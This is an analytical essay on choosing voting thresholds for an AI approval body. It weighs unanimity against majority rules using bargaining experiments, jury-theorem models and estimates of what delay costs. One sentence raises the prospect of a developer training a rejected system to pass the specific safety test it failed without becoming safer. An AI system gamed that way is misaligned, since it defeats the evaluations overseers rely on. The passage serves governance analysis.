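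The case for unanimity has experimental support. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2022) had laboratory subjects bargain over a surplus that might grow. As the theory predicts, majority rule could lead groups to settle when they would have done better to wait, and unanimity avoided this. They call this mistake "unjustified agreement", as distinct from "unjustified delay", where a group fails to agree although it has nothing to gain by waiting. But behaviour under majority rule differed a good deal from the theory's exact predictions, partly because subjects shared the surplus more equally than predicted.

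The choice between the two models depends on whether an objecting member can be compensated. Aghion and Bolton (2003), whom Compte and Jehiel discuss, show that unanimity stops being the best rule once payments are costly enough, because compensating everyone who loses can make a good project unprofitable. A developer might win over a hesitant regulator by sharing its test results, or a foreign government by offering early access. It has much less to offer a member that believes the model could cause a catastrophe, or a state that sees it as a military advantage for a rival. Buchanan and Tullock's defence of unanimity also relies on compensation, so it is weakest for objections like these, which an approval body exists to consider.

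### Public demands that cannot easily be withdrawn

Even members that can pay each other may agree late if they commit to demands beforehand. A government that announces it will block a deal unless it gets a particular concession will find it embarrassing to accept less. Hanken School of Economics' *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays* gives the example of Turkey, which took a tough public position before NATO's vote on admitting Finland and Sweden. The two countries agreed to lift arms embargoes, and the United States authorised a sale of F-16 fighter jets.

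Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, add such announcements to the game with a fixed surplus. At the start of each round, every member names the smallest share it will accept. That commitment holds with probability ρ. Otherwise the member finds what they call a loophole, such as new evidence that undermines its public argument, and is free to accept less. A randomly chosen member, not bound by its own commitment, then proposes a division. If the vote fails, another round begins and everyone's eventual gain is worth less.

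Buchanan and Tullock argued that a proposer who does not need every vote can leave out any member who demands too much. In this model, members therefore undercut each other until nobody asks for more than they would expect to get by waiting, and the first proposal passes. Under unanimity, members do not compete this way because the proposer needs every vote.

Members could still choose modest demands that fit together. But whenever one of them finds a loophole, the proposer pays that member less and keeps the difference, and the other members would each like to have claimed that difference in advance. A member that raises its demand by this amount gains if at least one of the other *n* − 2 responders has a loophole, and loses the same amount if none does. Raising the demand is worthwhile when a loophole is more likely than not. Immediate agreement can therefore be an equilibrium, in which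 no member gains by changing its behaviour, only if

$$\rho\ge\left(\tfrac12\right)^{1/(n-2)}$$

Immediate agreement is possible only if commitments hold at least 50% of the time with three members, 91% with nine and 98% with 38. If commitments hold 90% of the time, some delay is therefore unavoidable with nine or more members. Even in the symmetric equilibrium with the least delay, the formulas give a 57% chance of agreement per round with nine members, 23% with ten, 7% with eleven and 2% with twelve. There is also always a more aggressive equilibrium, in which every member bets that all the others will find loopholes.

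The fall from certain agreement to a 2% chance when four members join is too steep to use as a forecast, because the model assumes that members are all alike, have independent loopholes and make new commitments each round. As the time between rounds shrinks, loopholes within a single round become rare and immediate agreement becomes possible again, although equilibria with delay remain. A body that meets once a year is therefore more exposed to its members' public demands than one that can reconvene within days.

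The central result holds even when the proposer is also bound by its commitment. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) make this assumption in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* and still find that unanimity is "uniquely inefficient". Requiring all votes but one removes the delay completely, a conclusion they kept in the journal version (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025).

In the search model, lowering a large body's threshold from 38 of 38 to 37 of 38 would raise the value for patient members only from 2 to about 2.05. A founder therefore needs to know why members refuse. If they refuse to extract concessions, dropping one vote could remove most of the delay while leaving each member well protected. If they sincerely dislike many of the proposals, the threshold has to come down much further. The all-but-one result also assumes that members compete to be included, and its model leaves out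 alliances. Under that rule, two allied states that agreed to refuse together would have a joint veto.

Members may also gain by hiding how much they want a deal. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, study a proposer and two responders who each privately know what they would get if talks failed. Responders are harder to win over under unanimity because they benefit from appearing to have a good alternative.

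### Laboratory tests with groups of three and seven

Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to rise with group size, and to rise faster under stricter rules. Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested these ideas with students at Oxford, who divided a sum of money that shrank after each failed vote. Standard theory predicts that the first proposal in this game passes under both majority rule and unanimity, so every failed vote departed from that prediction.

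In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), Miller and Vanberg had 48 subjects bargain in groups of three over £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed round. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap came from needing one more vote, but individuals also became harder to satisfy. When an offer matched the theoretical value of waiting, 64% of recipients rejected it under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. A player who turned down a low offer under majority rule risked getting nothing from the next proposal, and in the last ten periods more than three quarters of majority-rule proposals gave one player nothing. Under unanimity nobody could be left out, and almost all proposals gave each player at least 30% of the money.

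Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, compared groups of three with groups of seven, using 101 subjects and sums of £20 and £50. This time each failed proposal halved the money. The table shows how many first-round proposals passed.

| Rule | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules, as Buchanan and Tullock expected. But the gap between the rules did not widen as groups grew. The failure rate under unanimity was 14 percentage points higher with three players and eight points higher with seven. The experiment had only two sessions for each combination of size and rule. Once Miller and Vanberg allow for differences between sessions, the effect of group size remains strong, but the effect of unanimity is significant only at the 10% level.

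Under unanimity, players in groups of three accepted 84% of the proposals that others made. If each of the six other players in a group of seven had accepted at that rate independently, only 35% of proposals would have passed. In fact 67% passed, because individual acceptance rose to 91% and yes votes tended to fall on the same proposals. Players in groups of seven also accepted 75% of offers that gave them less than an equal share, compared with 57% in groups of three. Miller and Vanberg had expected players in larger groups to be less willing to accept such offers, reasoning that they would lose less by refusing in order to look tough.

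Under majority rule, players accepted 67% of other people's proposals in groups of three but only 59% in groups of seven, largely because many proposals offered money to just enough players to win. If acceptance had stayed at 67%, about 90% of proposals would have passed in groups of seven, slightly more than in groups of three. The average share that proposers demanded for themselves also rose, from 1.21 times an equal share in groups of three to 1.75 times in groups of seven. Under unanimity it rose only from 1.07 to 1.28 times.

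The experiments therefore support the basic claim that strict rules and larger groups both cause delay, but they cast doubt on the steep decline predicted by treating each member's acceptance as fixed. They offer less guidance on the kind of disagreement an approval body would face, because every subject wanted some deal to pass and an offer close to an equal share was enough to win most votes. Subjects could not talk to each other or make public commitments, and the worst result of a vote was earning nothing, which left no one worse off than when they arrived.

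## How often harmful proposals pass under each threshold

In the bargaining experiments, every subject knew exactly what an offer was worth, but members of an approval body often won't know whether a step is harmful until after they vote. Suppose they all want to approve safe steps and refuse harmful ones, and vote differently only because each has different and imperfect evidence. Each vote is then a judgement about whether the step is harmful, and the threshold determines how the body combines those judgements.

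### When one yes is enough

The lowest possible threshold is one of *n*. The same rule applies in effect where no approval body exists, since a step goes ahead as soon as one actor that is able to take it decides to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such steps then happen too often, even if every actor cares only about the common good. If each of *N* actors mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one with probability *e*, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

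$$P=1-(1-e)^N$$

With an error rate of 0.3, the chance is 30% for one actor, 66% for three and 96% for nine.

This can happen even when no member is reckless, because the outcome depends on the most favourable of the nine estimates, which is usually too favourable, just as the winner of an auction has often overpaid. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to believe that a few rabbits would do little harm.

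The problem is worst for steps that are only moderately harmful. In the model, each actor's estimate differs from the true value by a random error that follows a bell curve. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead. At two standard deviations below zero, the chance falls to 9%, because few estimates are wrong by that much.

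Unanimity causes the reverse problem, since one mistaken refusal can stop a good step. If members also misjudge safe steps with probability 0.3, a nine-of-nine rule blocks 96% of them. Bostrom and colleagues count this as part of the unilateralist's curse, and suggest that some vetoes in the UN Security Council may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. They propose majority voting as one remedy, because the result then depends on the middle estimate instead of an extreme one. With nine members and the same error rates, a simple majority approves 10% of harmful steps and refuses 10% of safe ones.

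They also point out that the choice of voters can bias the result. If only actors able to take the step may vote, the vote leaves out those who decided early on that the step was a bad idea and never developed the ability to take it. An approval body made up only of frontier developers could have this bias.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, and mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. They reply that the successes may be easier to remember, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the unilateralist's curse in the past. The objection has less force when a single mistake could cause irreversible harm.

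### The best threshold for independent judges

We can find the best threshold between one and *n* by treating each vote as evidence of whether the proposal is safe. Suppose each member judges correctly with probability *p*, whether the proposal is safe or harmful. A yes vote is then *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely for a safe proposal as for a harmful one, so it multiplies the odds of safety by that factor, and a no vote divides them by it. With *p* = 0.7, the factor is 7/3, or about 2.3.

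Let *h* be the probability of harm before the vote, *C<sub>A</sub>* the cost of a wrongful approval and *C<sub>R</sub>* the cost of a wrongful refusal. After *j* yes votes and *n* − *j* no votes, the body should approve if

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2j-n}\ge\frac{C_A\,h}{C_R\,(1-h)}$$

The left side is the strength of the evidence from the votes. The right side is how strong it needs to be, given the costs and the starting odds. If *L* is the natural logarithm of the right side, the best threshold is

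$$k=\frac{n}{2}+\frac{L}{2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

rounded up to a whole number. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, derive a more general version that allows members to be better at recognising one kind of step than the other.

The table gives the best thresholds when members are right 70% of the time, proposals are equally likely to be harmful or safe, and a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The 100-to-1 ratio is an example, and the evidence on its size in AI decisions comes later.

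| Members | Best threshold | Share of members | Safe steps approved | Harmful steps approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never approve | – | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 7 | 100% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 9 | 8 | 89% | 20% | 0.04% |
| 15 | 11 | 73% | 52% | 0.07% |
| 51 | 29 | 57% | 98% | 0.006% |

A five-member body should never approve anything, because even five yes votes make safety only 69 times as likely as harm. For bodies of seven or more, each threshold in the table requires yes votes to outnumber no votes by seven. Votes of seven to none and 29 to 22 therefore both put the odds of safety at 377 to one.

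The threshold is about 2.7 votes above half the membership, before rounding, whatever the size of the body. Making a wrongful approval ten times worse adds another 1.4 votes. Members' accuracy matters more. The margin is one vote if they are right 90% of the time, but almost six if they are right 60% of the time. In the latter case, a nine-member body should approve nothing, because even a unanimous vote would fall short of the threshold.

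Because the margin is a fixed number of votes, the required share falls as the body grows. Laslier and Weibull prove that it approaches one half if members recognise safe and harmful steps equally well. This holds for any weights given to the two errors, provided the weights stay within fixed limits. If members recognise one kind of step better, the share approaches a different limit, which is 64% for the judges in the first section's table, who approve 90% of safe steps and 30% of harmful ones. With nine members, their best threshold is six votes if the two errors are equally bad and eight if a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

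If an unwanted approval is 100 times as bad as an unwanted refusal, a body of 51 should require unanimity under Rae's model, but only 29 votes if its members are judges who are each right 70% of the time. Rae's members vote no because a proposal would hurt them, and a larger majority doesn't reduce that harm. The judges vote no because they think the proposal is dangerous, and a vote of 29 to 22 is good evidence that the 22 are mistaken. A founder's choice between a high fixed share and a fixed margin therefore depends on which of these reasons members usually have for voting no.

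Members who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how bad a wrongful approval is compared with a wrongful rejection. In a body of 51, a member who considers the two errors equally bad would want a threshold of 26 votes, and one who considers a wrongful approval 1,000 times as bad would want 30. In a body of nine, they would want five and nine. Agreeing on a rule should be easier in the larger body because the same four-vote gap is a smaller share of the membership.

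Members may also differ in competence, in which case the best rule gives more weight to the better judges (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002, *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*). By the calculation above, a member who is right 90% of the time should count 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70% of the time. But a charter often has to fix the rule before the members are known, and governments may not accept a ranking of their competence.

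### When members share their evidence

All these thresholds assume that members make mistakes independently. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be safe or harmful before the vote. Nine independent yes votes, each from a member who is right 90% of the time, would put the odds of safety at 387 million to one. But if all nine members follow one test report that is right 90% of the time, their votes add no evidence beyond the report, and the odds are only nine to one. If a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the body should then refuse the proposal despite the unanimous vote.

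Laslier and Weibull include shared evidence in the odds before the vote. A favourable report of this quality would lower the best threshold by 1.3 votes for members who are right 70% of the time, whatever the size of the body. The members' votes then need to reflect something beyond the report, such as their own tests or a different reading of the results.

Partial sharing is also costly. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors, the share of yes votes is as variable as it would be with

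$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent members. At a correlation of 0.2, nine members are worth about 3.5 independent ones by this measure and 51 are worth 4.6. No number of members is worth more than five. The body may therefore never gather enough evidence to justify a lower share of votes, however many members it admits.

Raising the threshold does not prevent errors that all members share. Suppose nine members each judge proposals correctly 70% of the time. In one case out of ten, they all repeat the verdict of a shared test with the same accuracy, and otherwise they judge independently. Harmful proposals then pass at least 3% of the time under every threshold, including unanimity. With a threshold of seven votes, the rate is 3.4%, compared with 0.43% if members always judged independently.

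In this example, a vote of eight to one is much better evidence of safety than a vote of nine to none. The single no vote shows that the members were judging independently, so the odds of safety are 377 to one. After a unanimous yes they are only 3.5 to one, because most unanimous approvals of harmful steps come from the shared test. *When Consensus Acquits* makes a similar argument about judges who may have been bribed or pressured into agreement. It discusses the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

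Few governments would accept a charter that rejected any proposal with unanimous approval. A body could instead require members to say which evaluations they relied on, and count members who relied on the same evaluation as a single source when deciding whether it had enough evidence. Some members would need to run separate tests, which could be expensive, and some may lack the access or expertise.

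### When a developer asks again

Repeated submissions raise the risk. Under a seven-of-nine rule, a harmful system has a 0.43% chance of approval on each ballot and about a 19% chance over 50 independent ballots. This is the unilateralist's curse with ballots in place of actors, because one mistaken approval is enough. The chance that at least one harmful system passes is the same if 50 developers each submit a different one once.

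Members who recognised a danger in March will probably remember it in June, so their errors on successive ballots will not be fully independent. This makes resubmitting an unchanged system less effective. But a developer may learn which test its system failed and train the system to pass that test without making it safer.

Raising the threshold to eight votes of nine cuts the chance that a harmful system passes at least once in 50 ballots to 2%, but a safe system then has only a 20% chance of passing each ballot. A better approach is to keep counting the votes from earlier ballots. The best threshold over several ballots is half of all the votes cast plus the same 2.7. If a system gets five yes votes out of nine on its first ballot, it needs seven on the second to reach 12 out of 18. If it gets only four, it needs eight.

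Under this running count, a harmful system would have at most a 1% chance of ever being approved, no matter how often the developer returned, because at most 1 in 100 harmful systems would ever produce evidence strong enough to make safety 100 times as likely as harm. A safe system would almost certainly pass eventually. The count should restart only if the developer has changed the system enough to make the earlier judgements irrelevant, and the charter would need to specify who decides that.

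### Members who reason about being decisive

So far we have assumed that each member votes as its own evidence suggests. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that a juror who cares about the verdict will not always do this. In its model, requiring unanimity to convict can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and the risk of convicting an innocent defendant may increase with the size of the jury. Approving a harmful proposal corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

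A member should base its vote on what it would know if that vote decided the result. Under a nine-of-nine rule, its vote matters only if the other eight have all voted yes. If they voted according to their own evidence, and each is right 70% of the time, then given eight favourable judgements and the member's own unfavourable one, the odds that the proposal is safe are 377 to one. A member who considers approving a harmful proposal as bad as rejecting a safe one should therefore vote yes, despite its own evidence.

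But if every member reasoned like this, a member would learn nothing from the other eight yes votes and would again have reason to follow its own evidence. In equilibrium, members with favourable evidence always vote yes, while those with unfavourable evidence vote yes just often enough that they gain nothing by changing how they vote. With nine members, that is 77% of the time. The table shows the results under unanimity when harm and safety are equally likely and both errors are equally bad.

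| Members | Harmful steps approved, honest votes | Harmful steps approved, strategic votes | Safe steps approved, honest votes | Safe steps approved, strategic votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 14% | 34% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 20% | 4% | 52% |
| 38 | Almost none | 22% | Almost none | 53% |

With strategic members, unanimity approves more harmful steps as the body grows. In a body of nine, it approves more harmful steps and fewer safe ones than a simple majority rule with honest members, which approves 10% of harmful steps and 90% of safe ones.

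The size of the effect depends heavily on how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal. If it is 100 times as bad, members with unfavourable evidence vote yes only 10% of the time in a nine-member body. Unanimity then approves about 0.01% of harmful steps and 6% of safe ones. Wrongful approvals are more common than they would be if members voted honestly, but still very rare. For a body that considers wrongful approval a catastrophe, the main fault of unanimity is still that it refuses almost everything.

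Austen-Smith and Banks proved in 1996 that when members are equally competent and agree about the costs, honest voting is an equilibrium only under the best threshold. Laslier and Weibull extend the analysis to members with different views of the costs. In the example with a cost ratio of 100, seven members should require unanimity, and each can safely vote on its own evidence. If two more join and the body still requires unanimity, every member has a reason to sometimes vote yes against its own evidence. Keeping the same threshold as the body grows can therefore make a yes vote a less reliable sign of what the member's evidence showed.

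Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that when members differ in competence, even the best threshold for equally weighted votes can give the least competent members a reason to vote against their own judgement. If the body uses the best set of weights instead, honest voting is rational for every member.

Lone actors can reason in the same way. When any one of them can act alone, its decision matters only if all the others hold back, which suggests that they have found something wrong. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* gives an example of 15 people who are each right 75% of the time about whether to publish a risky paper. In equilibrium, someone who thinks publication would be good goes ahead only about 15% of the time. By the same formulas, this reasoning lowers the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper from 99% to 43%, but raises the chance that nobody publishes a good one from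 almost zero to 18%. A majority vote among the same people would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so voting works much better than careful reasoning by each actor.

### Discussion before the vote

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's critics thought jurors' ability to talk made a large difference. In his reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), Coughlan adds either communication before the vote or the possibility of a mistrial to their model. He finds general conditions under which jurors vote honestly in equilibrium, and shows that under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

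Members can simply hold a straw vote, a non-binding poll whose totals everyone sees. If nine members report their evidence honestly and seven reports are favourable, all nine then have the same information. If they also agree about the downsides, they will vote the same way in the binding ballot, and the formal threshold makes no difference.

Mistrials are harder to apply to an approval body. In Coughlan's version, a jury must be unanimous to convict or acquit, and a jury that does neither can vote again without penalty. For an approval body, each new ballot adds delay, and under Coughlan's mechanism the body would have to keep voting until all its members either approved or rejected the step.

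A straw vote works only if members want similar things. Suppose eight members of a nine-member body consider a wrongful approval 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and the ninth considers it ten times as bad. The eight want at least eight favourable judgements before approving, but the ninth wants only six. If seven of the others report favourable evidence and the ninth has unfavourable evidence, the ninth can bring the total to eight by falsely reporting favourable evidence. Laslier and Weibull give a numerical example in which members with extreme views gain by hiding what they know. They also show that a straw vote can fail even in a like-minded group, because nobody has a reason to report honestly if everyone expects the poll to be uninformative.

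Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) found that honest discussion is especially difficult when members have vetoes and are unsure of each other's preferences. When a vote requiring unanimity follows an honest poll, the most cautious member decides the outcome, so the others have a reason to exaggerate how safe a step looks. In Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people thought. A body that includes rival developers or states would have more reason to worry about this than a jury of strangers with no stake in the verdict.

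Laslier and Weibull suggest another way to encourage honest voting. Under simple majority rule, members of a large enough group will vote on their own evidence if they even slightly dislike voting against their beliefs. They will also do so if the group publishes individual votes and they care how they will look once the right decision is known. This is a reason for an approval body to publish votes, although publication works less well for wrongful refusals, which are rarely discovered.

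Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), tested these predictions on groups of three and six. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But the theory explained individual votes better than it explained group decisions. Goeree and Yariv (2011) later found that when subjects could communicate before voting, the voting rule had much less effect on group decisions.

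### Adding a separate veto

Under unanimity, a member can't vote no to express doubt without also blocking the proposal. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) proposes giving members three options: yes, no and veto. A proposal passes if it gets at least *k* yes votes and nobody vetoes it. A member with weak unfavourable evidence can then vote no and leave the result to the others.

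Bouton and colleagues illustrate the new rule with three members who vote on a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each member receives evidence that is right two thirds of the time, and the best decision is to adopt the reform if at least two members have favourable evidence. Some members may oppose the reform whatever the facts. They will veto it under both unanimity and the new rule, so the two rules can produce different results only when no such member is present. Bouton and colleagues report that, in that case, the members make the right decision about 88% of the time under unanimity and always under the new rule with two yes votes required.

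The 88% appears to be relative to the best result that three such judgements allow, because "always right" means always following the combined evidence, which can mislead. If "right" instead means correct about whether the reform is good, the members are right 65% of the time under unanimity and 74% under the new rule. That gain is still substantial, and every member keeps its veto.

Bouton and colleagues prove that when all members without a fixed objection weigh the two errors alike, no member expects to do worse under the new rule than under unanimity, even after seeing its own evidence. They extend the comparison to three members with different levels of caution, partly by checking a large grid of cases numerically, and the new rule does better in every case on the grid. However, their result applies to the better of two equilibria. In the other, nobody votes no. Every proposal that isn't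 vetoed then has more than enough yes votes, so a single no has the same effect as a yes, and members choose between yes and veto as they would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues think members are unlikely to settle on this equilibrium because it is worse for them and breaks down if those with unfavourable evidence occasionally vote no.

The UN Security Council has developed a similar rule through practice. Under the wording of its Charter, a permanent member's voluntary abstention is a veto, but the Council has consistently not counted it as one. A permanent member can therefore withhold its support without blocking a resolution that gets the required nine yes votes. Between 1946 and 1997, the Council adopted 1,068 resolutions, 300 of them without a yes vote from every permanent member. In December 1973 it adopted one with all five abstaining.

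*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) tested the rule with groups of nine students in Bonn. A computer chose a red or a blue jar, showed each student one ball from it, and paid everyone if the group guessed the jar correctly. Choosing blue was equivalent to approval. In one setting, each ball matched its jar 70% of the time. In the other, a student saw a blue ball 99% of the time if the jar was blue and a red ball 30% of the time if it was red, so one red ball was stronger evidence than eight blue ones. The table shows how often groups were wrong in the second half of each session.

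| Rule | Balls match the jar 70% of the time | One red ball is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with a separate veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

In the first setting, the separate veto cut mistakes to a third of the level under unanimity and did almost as well as a simple majority. Almost all the extra mistakes under unanimity were wrongful refusals. Groups hardly ever approved when most of the evidence was unfavourable, although the strategic model predicted they would in 10 to 20% of such cases. Students who saw a red ball voted for blue 53% of the time, short of the predicted 77%, and 31% of students blocked every time they saw a red ball. A single member like that can keep a group from approving something harmful, but will also stop many good proposals. The experiment paid the same for avoiding either error, so people who feared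 wrongful approvals more would probably have blocked even more often.

The second setting is the best case for unanimity. Unanimity and the separate veto did not differ by a statistically significant amount there, and simple majority did much worse than both. An approval body would face a similar situation if safety tests often missed a dangerous capability but almost never reported one that wasn't there. One confirmed failure should then outweigh many clean results. Unanimity would still lose its advantage as the body grew, because false alarms would accumulate. With evidence of this quality and even odds of harm, unanimity is the best rule under the general threshold formula only up to ten members if wrongful approval and wrongful rejection are equally bad, and up to 24 if wrongful approval is 100 times as bad.

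A separate veto lets members use a no vote for ordinary doubts and save the veto for strong evidence. It does not stop a member from holding out for concessions or vetoing everything.

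## What delay and wrongful approval cost in AI decisions

The formula for the best threshold depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful step than to refuse a safe one, which cannot be determined from the votes. The earlier examples assumed a ratio of 100 to one. In an AI decision, this ratio combines several kinds of loss, most of which grow as members take longer to decide.

Let *h* be the probability that a proposed step is harmful. The expected cost of requiring *k* votes is then roughly

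$$C(k)=h\,a_k\,A+(1-h)(b+g)\,T_k+e\,r_k-V_k$$

The threshold affects four of these quantities. The chance that a harmful step eventually passes is *a<sub>k</sub>*, the number of months a safe step waits is *T<sub>k</sub>*, the number of reviews is *r<sub>k</sub>*, and the value of what people learn in the meantime is *V<sub>k</sub>*. The threshold does not affect the other four. The loss from a wrongful approval is *A*. Each month of delay forgoes benefits worth *b* and loses ground worth *g* to outsiders, the developers and states that the vote does not bind. The burden of evaluation and negotiation for each review is *e*.

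Raising the threshold lowers *a<sub>k</sub>* and usually raises the other three. Buchanan and Tullock would count most of the second and third terms as decision cost.

### A price for each term

The harm from a wrongful approval is the hardest term to estimate. Other industries have set limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. For AI, Koessler and colleagues considered risk estimates too unreliable to settle a decision alone and recommended using them mainly to help choose capability thresholds, the abilities at which a model needs extra safeguards.

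*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless proposes capping existential risk at 1% per company per month. That is about 11% over a year, more than 1,000 times the UK nuclear limit, although the two limits cover different harms. Members who disagree this much about acceptable risk would struggle to agree on *A*.

The harm from a wrongful approval also depends on whether members can undo it. For a model on the developer's own servers, the total is roughly the harm per month multiplied by the months needed to notice the problem and switch the model off, plus any damage that outlasts the model. If members notice after two months and take three more to agree on withdrawal, the model causes harm for five months. A rule that let them agree in one month would reduce that to three. Once a developer has published a model's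 weights, no withdrawal rule can limit the harm.

*A* should include only harm that a refusal would have prevented. If an outsider will release an equally dangerous system six months later, refusing a member's system delays the danger by six months, which is valuable mainly if people use the time to prepare. A refusal also stops protecting people once a model that anyone can download matches the refused system.

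Lost benefits are easier to measure. A developer's expected sales are a starting point, although customers often value a service at more than its price and can sometimes switch to an older model or a competitor's. Researchers could also compare what customers did before, during and after the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's two models.

A body can estimate the cost of evaluation and negotiation from its own budget and its members' staff time. The economist Charles Jones estimated in 2025 that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). If he is even roughly right, the salaries and computing time for a review are small compared with what is at stake, and the delay it causes is likely to cost more than they do.

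Delay can also make a review go out of date. Suppose test results are valid for six months and the members vote every three months. If the nine judges from the first section consider each safe system afresh at each ballot, then under unanimity 38% of safe systems fail their first two ballots and need new tests, compared with 0.3% under a seven-of-nine rule.

The value of learning is uncertain because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces danger. Gan fits a figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and in his scenario a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the danger in 2.9 months. Six months would then cut the danger to about a quarter and a year to about an eighteenth. If research were half as productive, six months would cut the danger only by about half. Refusing a model does not by itself make the developer spend the delay on safety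 research, so a charter that counts on learning has to specify who will do the research. Learning that makes later votes more accurate already lowers *a<sub>k</sub>*, so the body should not count it again in *V<sub>k</sub>*.

### What six or twelve months amount to

AI systems are completing steadily longer tasks. METR, which evaluates them, measures the length of task that a system completes with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter measure that requires 80% success. At these rates, task length grows by a factor of about three to four in six months and seven to 17 in a year. The recent pace is hard to confirm because the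 best systems have reached task lengths above 16 hours, where METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late can follow the original research path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. It still reaches each milestone a year late, but it has much more computing power left for safety research and customers.

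How long a country can delay without losing its lead depends on its closest rival. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

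By these estimates, if a leading country's main rival is outside the body, a six-month review could use up most of the country's margin, and a 12-month review could use up all of it. If both are members, the same delay harms each much less because neither gains on the other. Adding a major rival can therefore lower *g* enough to justify a higher threshold, even though the new member slows agreement.

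The size of *g*, and possibly its sign, depends on how dangerous members believe superintelligence to be, and they may disagree. Critics of a pause treat the loss of ground to rivals as decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the think tank AEI's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", then uses game theory to question the assumption that pausing the development of superintelligence goes against a state's own interest. If a catastrophe would also harm the first country to build such a system, waiting spares that country the risk of causing one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states that weigh the gain from moving first against that danger, but leaves the value of the option to wait for later work.

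### The break-even ratio for nine members

Suppose the nine judges from the first section, who each approve 90% of safe steps and 30% of harmful ones, vote once and a refusal is final. Raising the threshold from seven votes to nine increases wrongful refusals from 5.3% to 61.3% of safe steps and reduces wrongful approvals from 0.429% to 0.002% of harmful ones. If safe and harmful steps are equally common, unanimity is better only when

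$$\frac{\text{cost of a wrongful approval}}{\text{cost of a wrongful refusal}}>\frac{0.6126-0.0530}{0.00429-0.00002}\approx131$$

Unanimity is still not the best rule at 131. Repeating the calculation one vote at a time gives the best threshold for each range of the ratio.

| Cost of a wrongful approval, as a multiple of a wrongful refusal | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.1 | 5 of 9 |
| 0.1 to 2.1 | 6 of 9 |
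| 2.1 to 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 45 to 937 | 8 of 9 |
| 937 to 19,683 | 9 of 9 |
| Above 19,683 | Never approve |

A member who thinks a wrongful approval is 200 times as bad as a delay should prefer a threshold of eight votes out of nine, then unanimity, then seven out of nine. Each threshold is best over a wide range of these ratios, so members whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can often accept the same threshold.

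If only one proposal in ten is harmful, every figure in the first column is multiplied by nine, and unanimity is better than a seven-of-nine threshold only above a ratio of about 1,180. A body that sees mostly routine proposals should therefore be less willing to require unanimity than one that sees only the most dangerous systems.

Shared mistakes also affect whether the body should approve anything at all. If these judges all repeat the verdict of a shared test in one case out of ten, as in the earlier example, the break-even ratio between seven and nine votes is still 131, because the threshold makes no difference in those cases. But refusing everything becomes the best policy once the ratio exceeds 28, so no ratio would justify unanimity. A body that considers wrongful approval 100 times as bad would need separate tests before it could approve anything.

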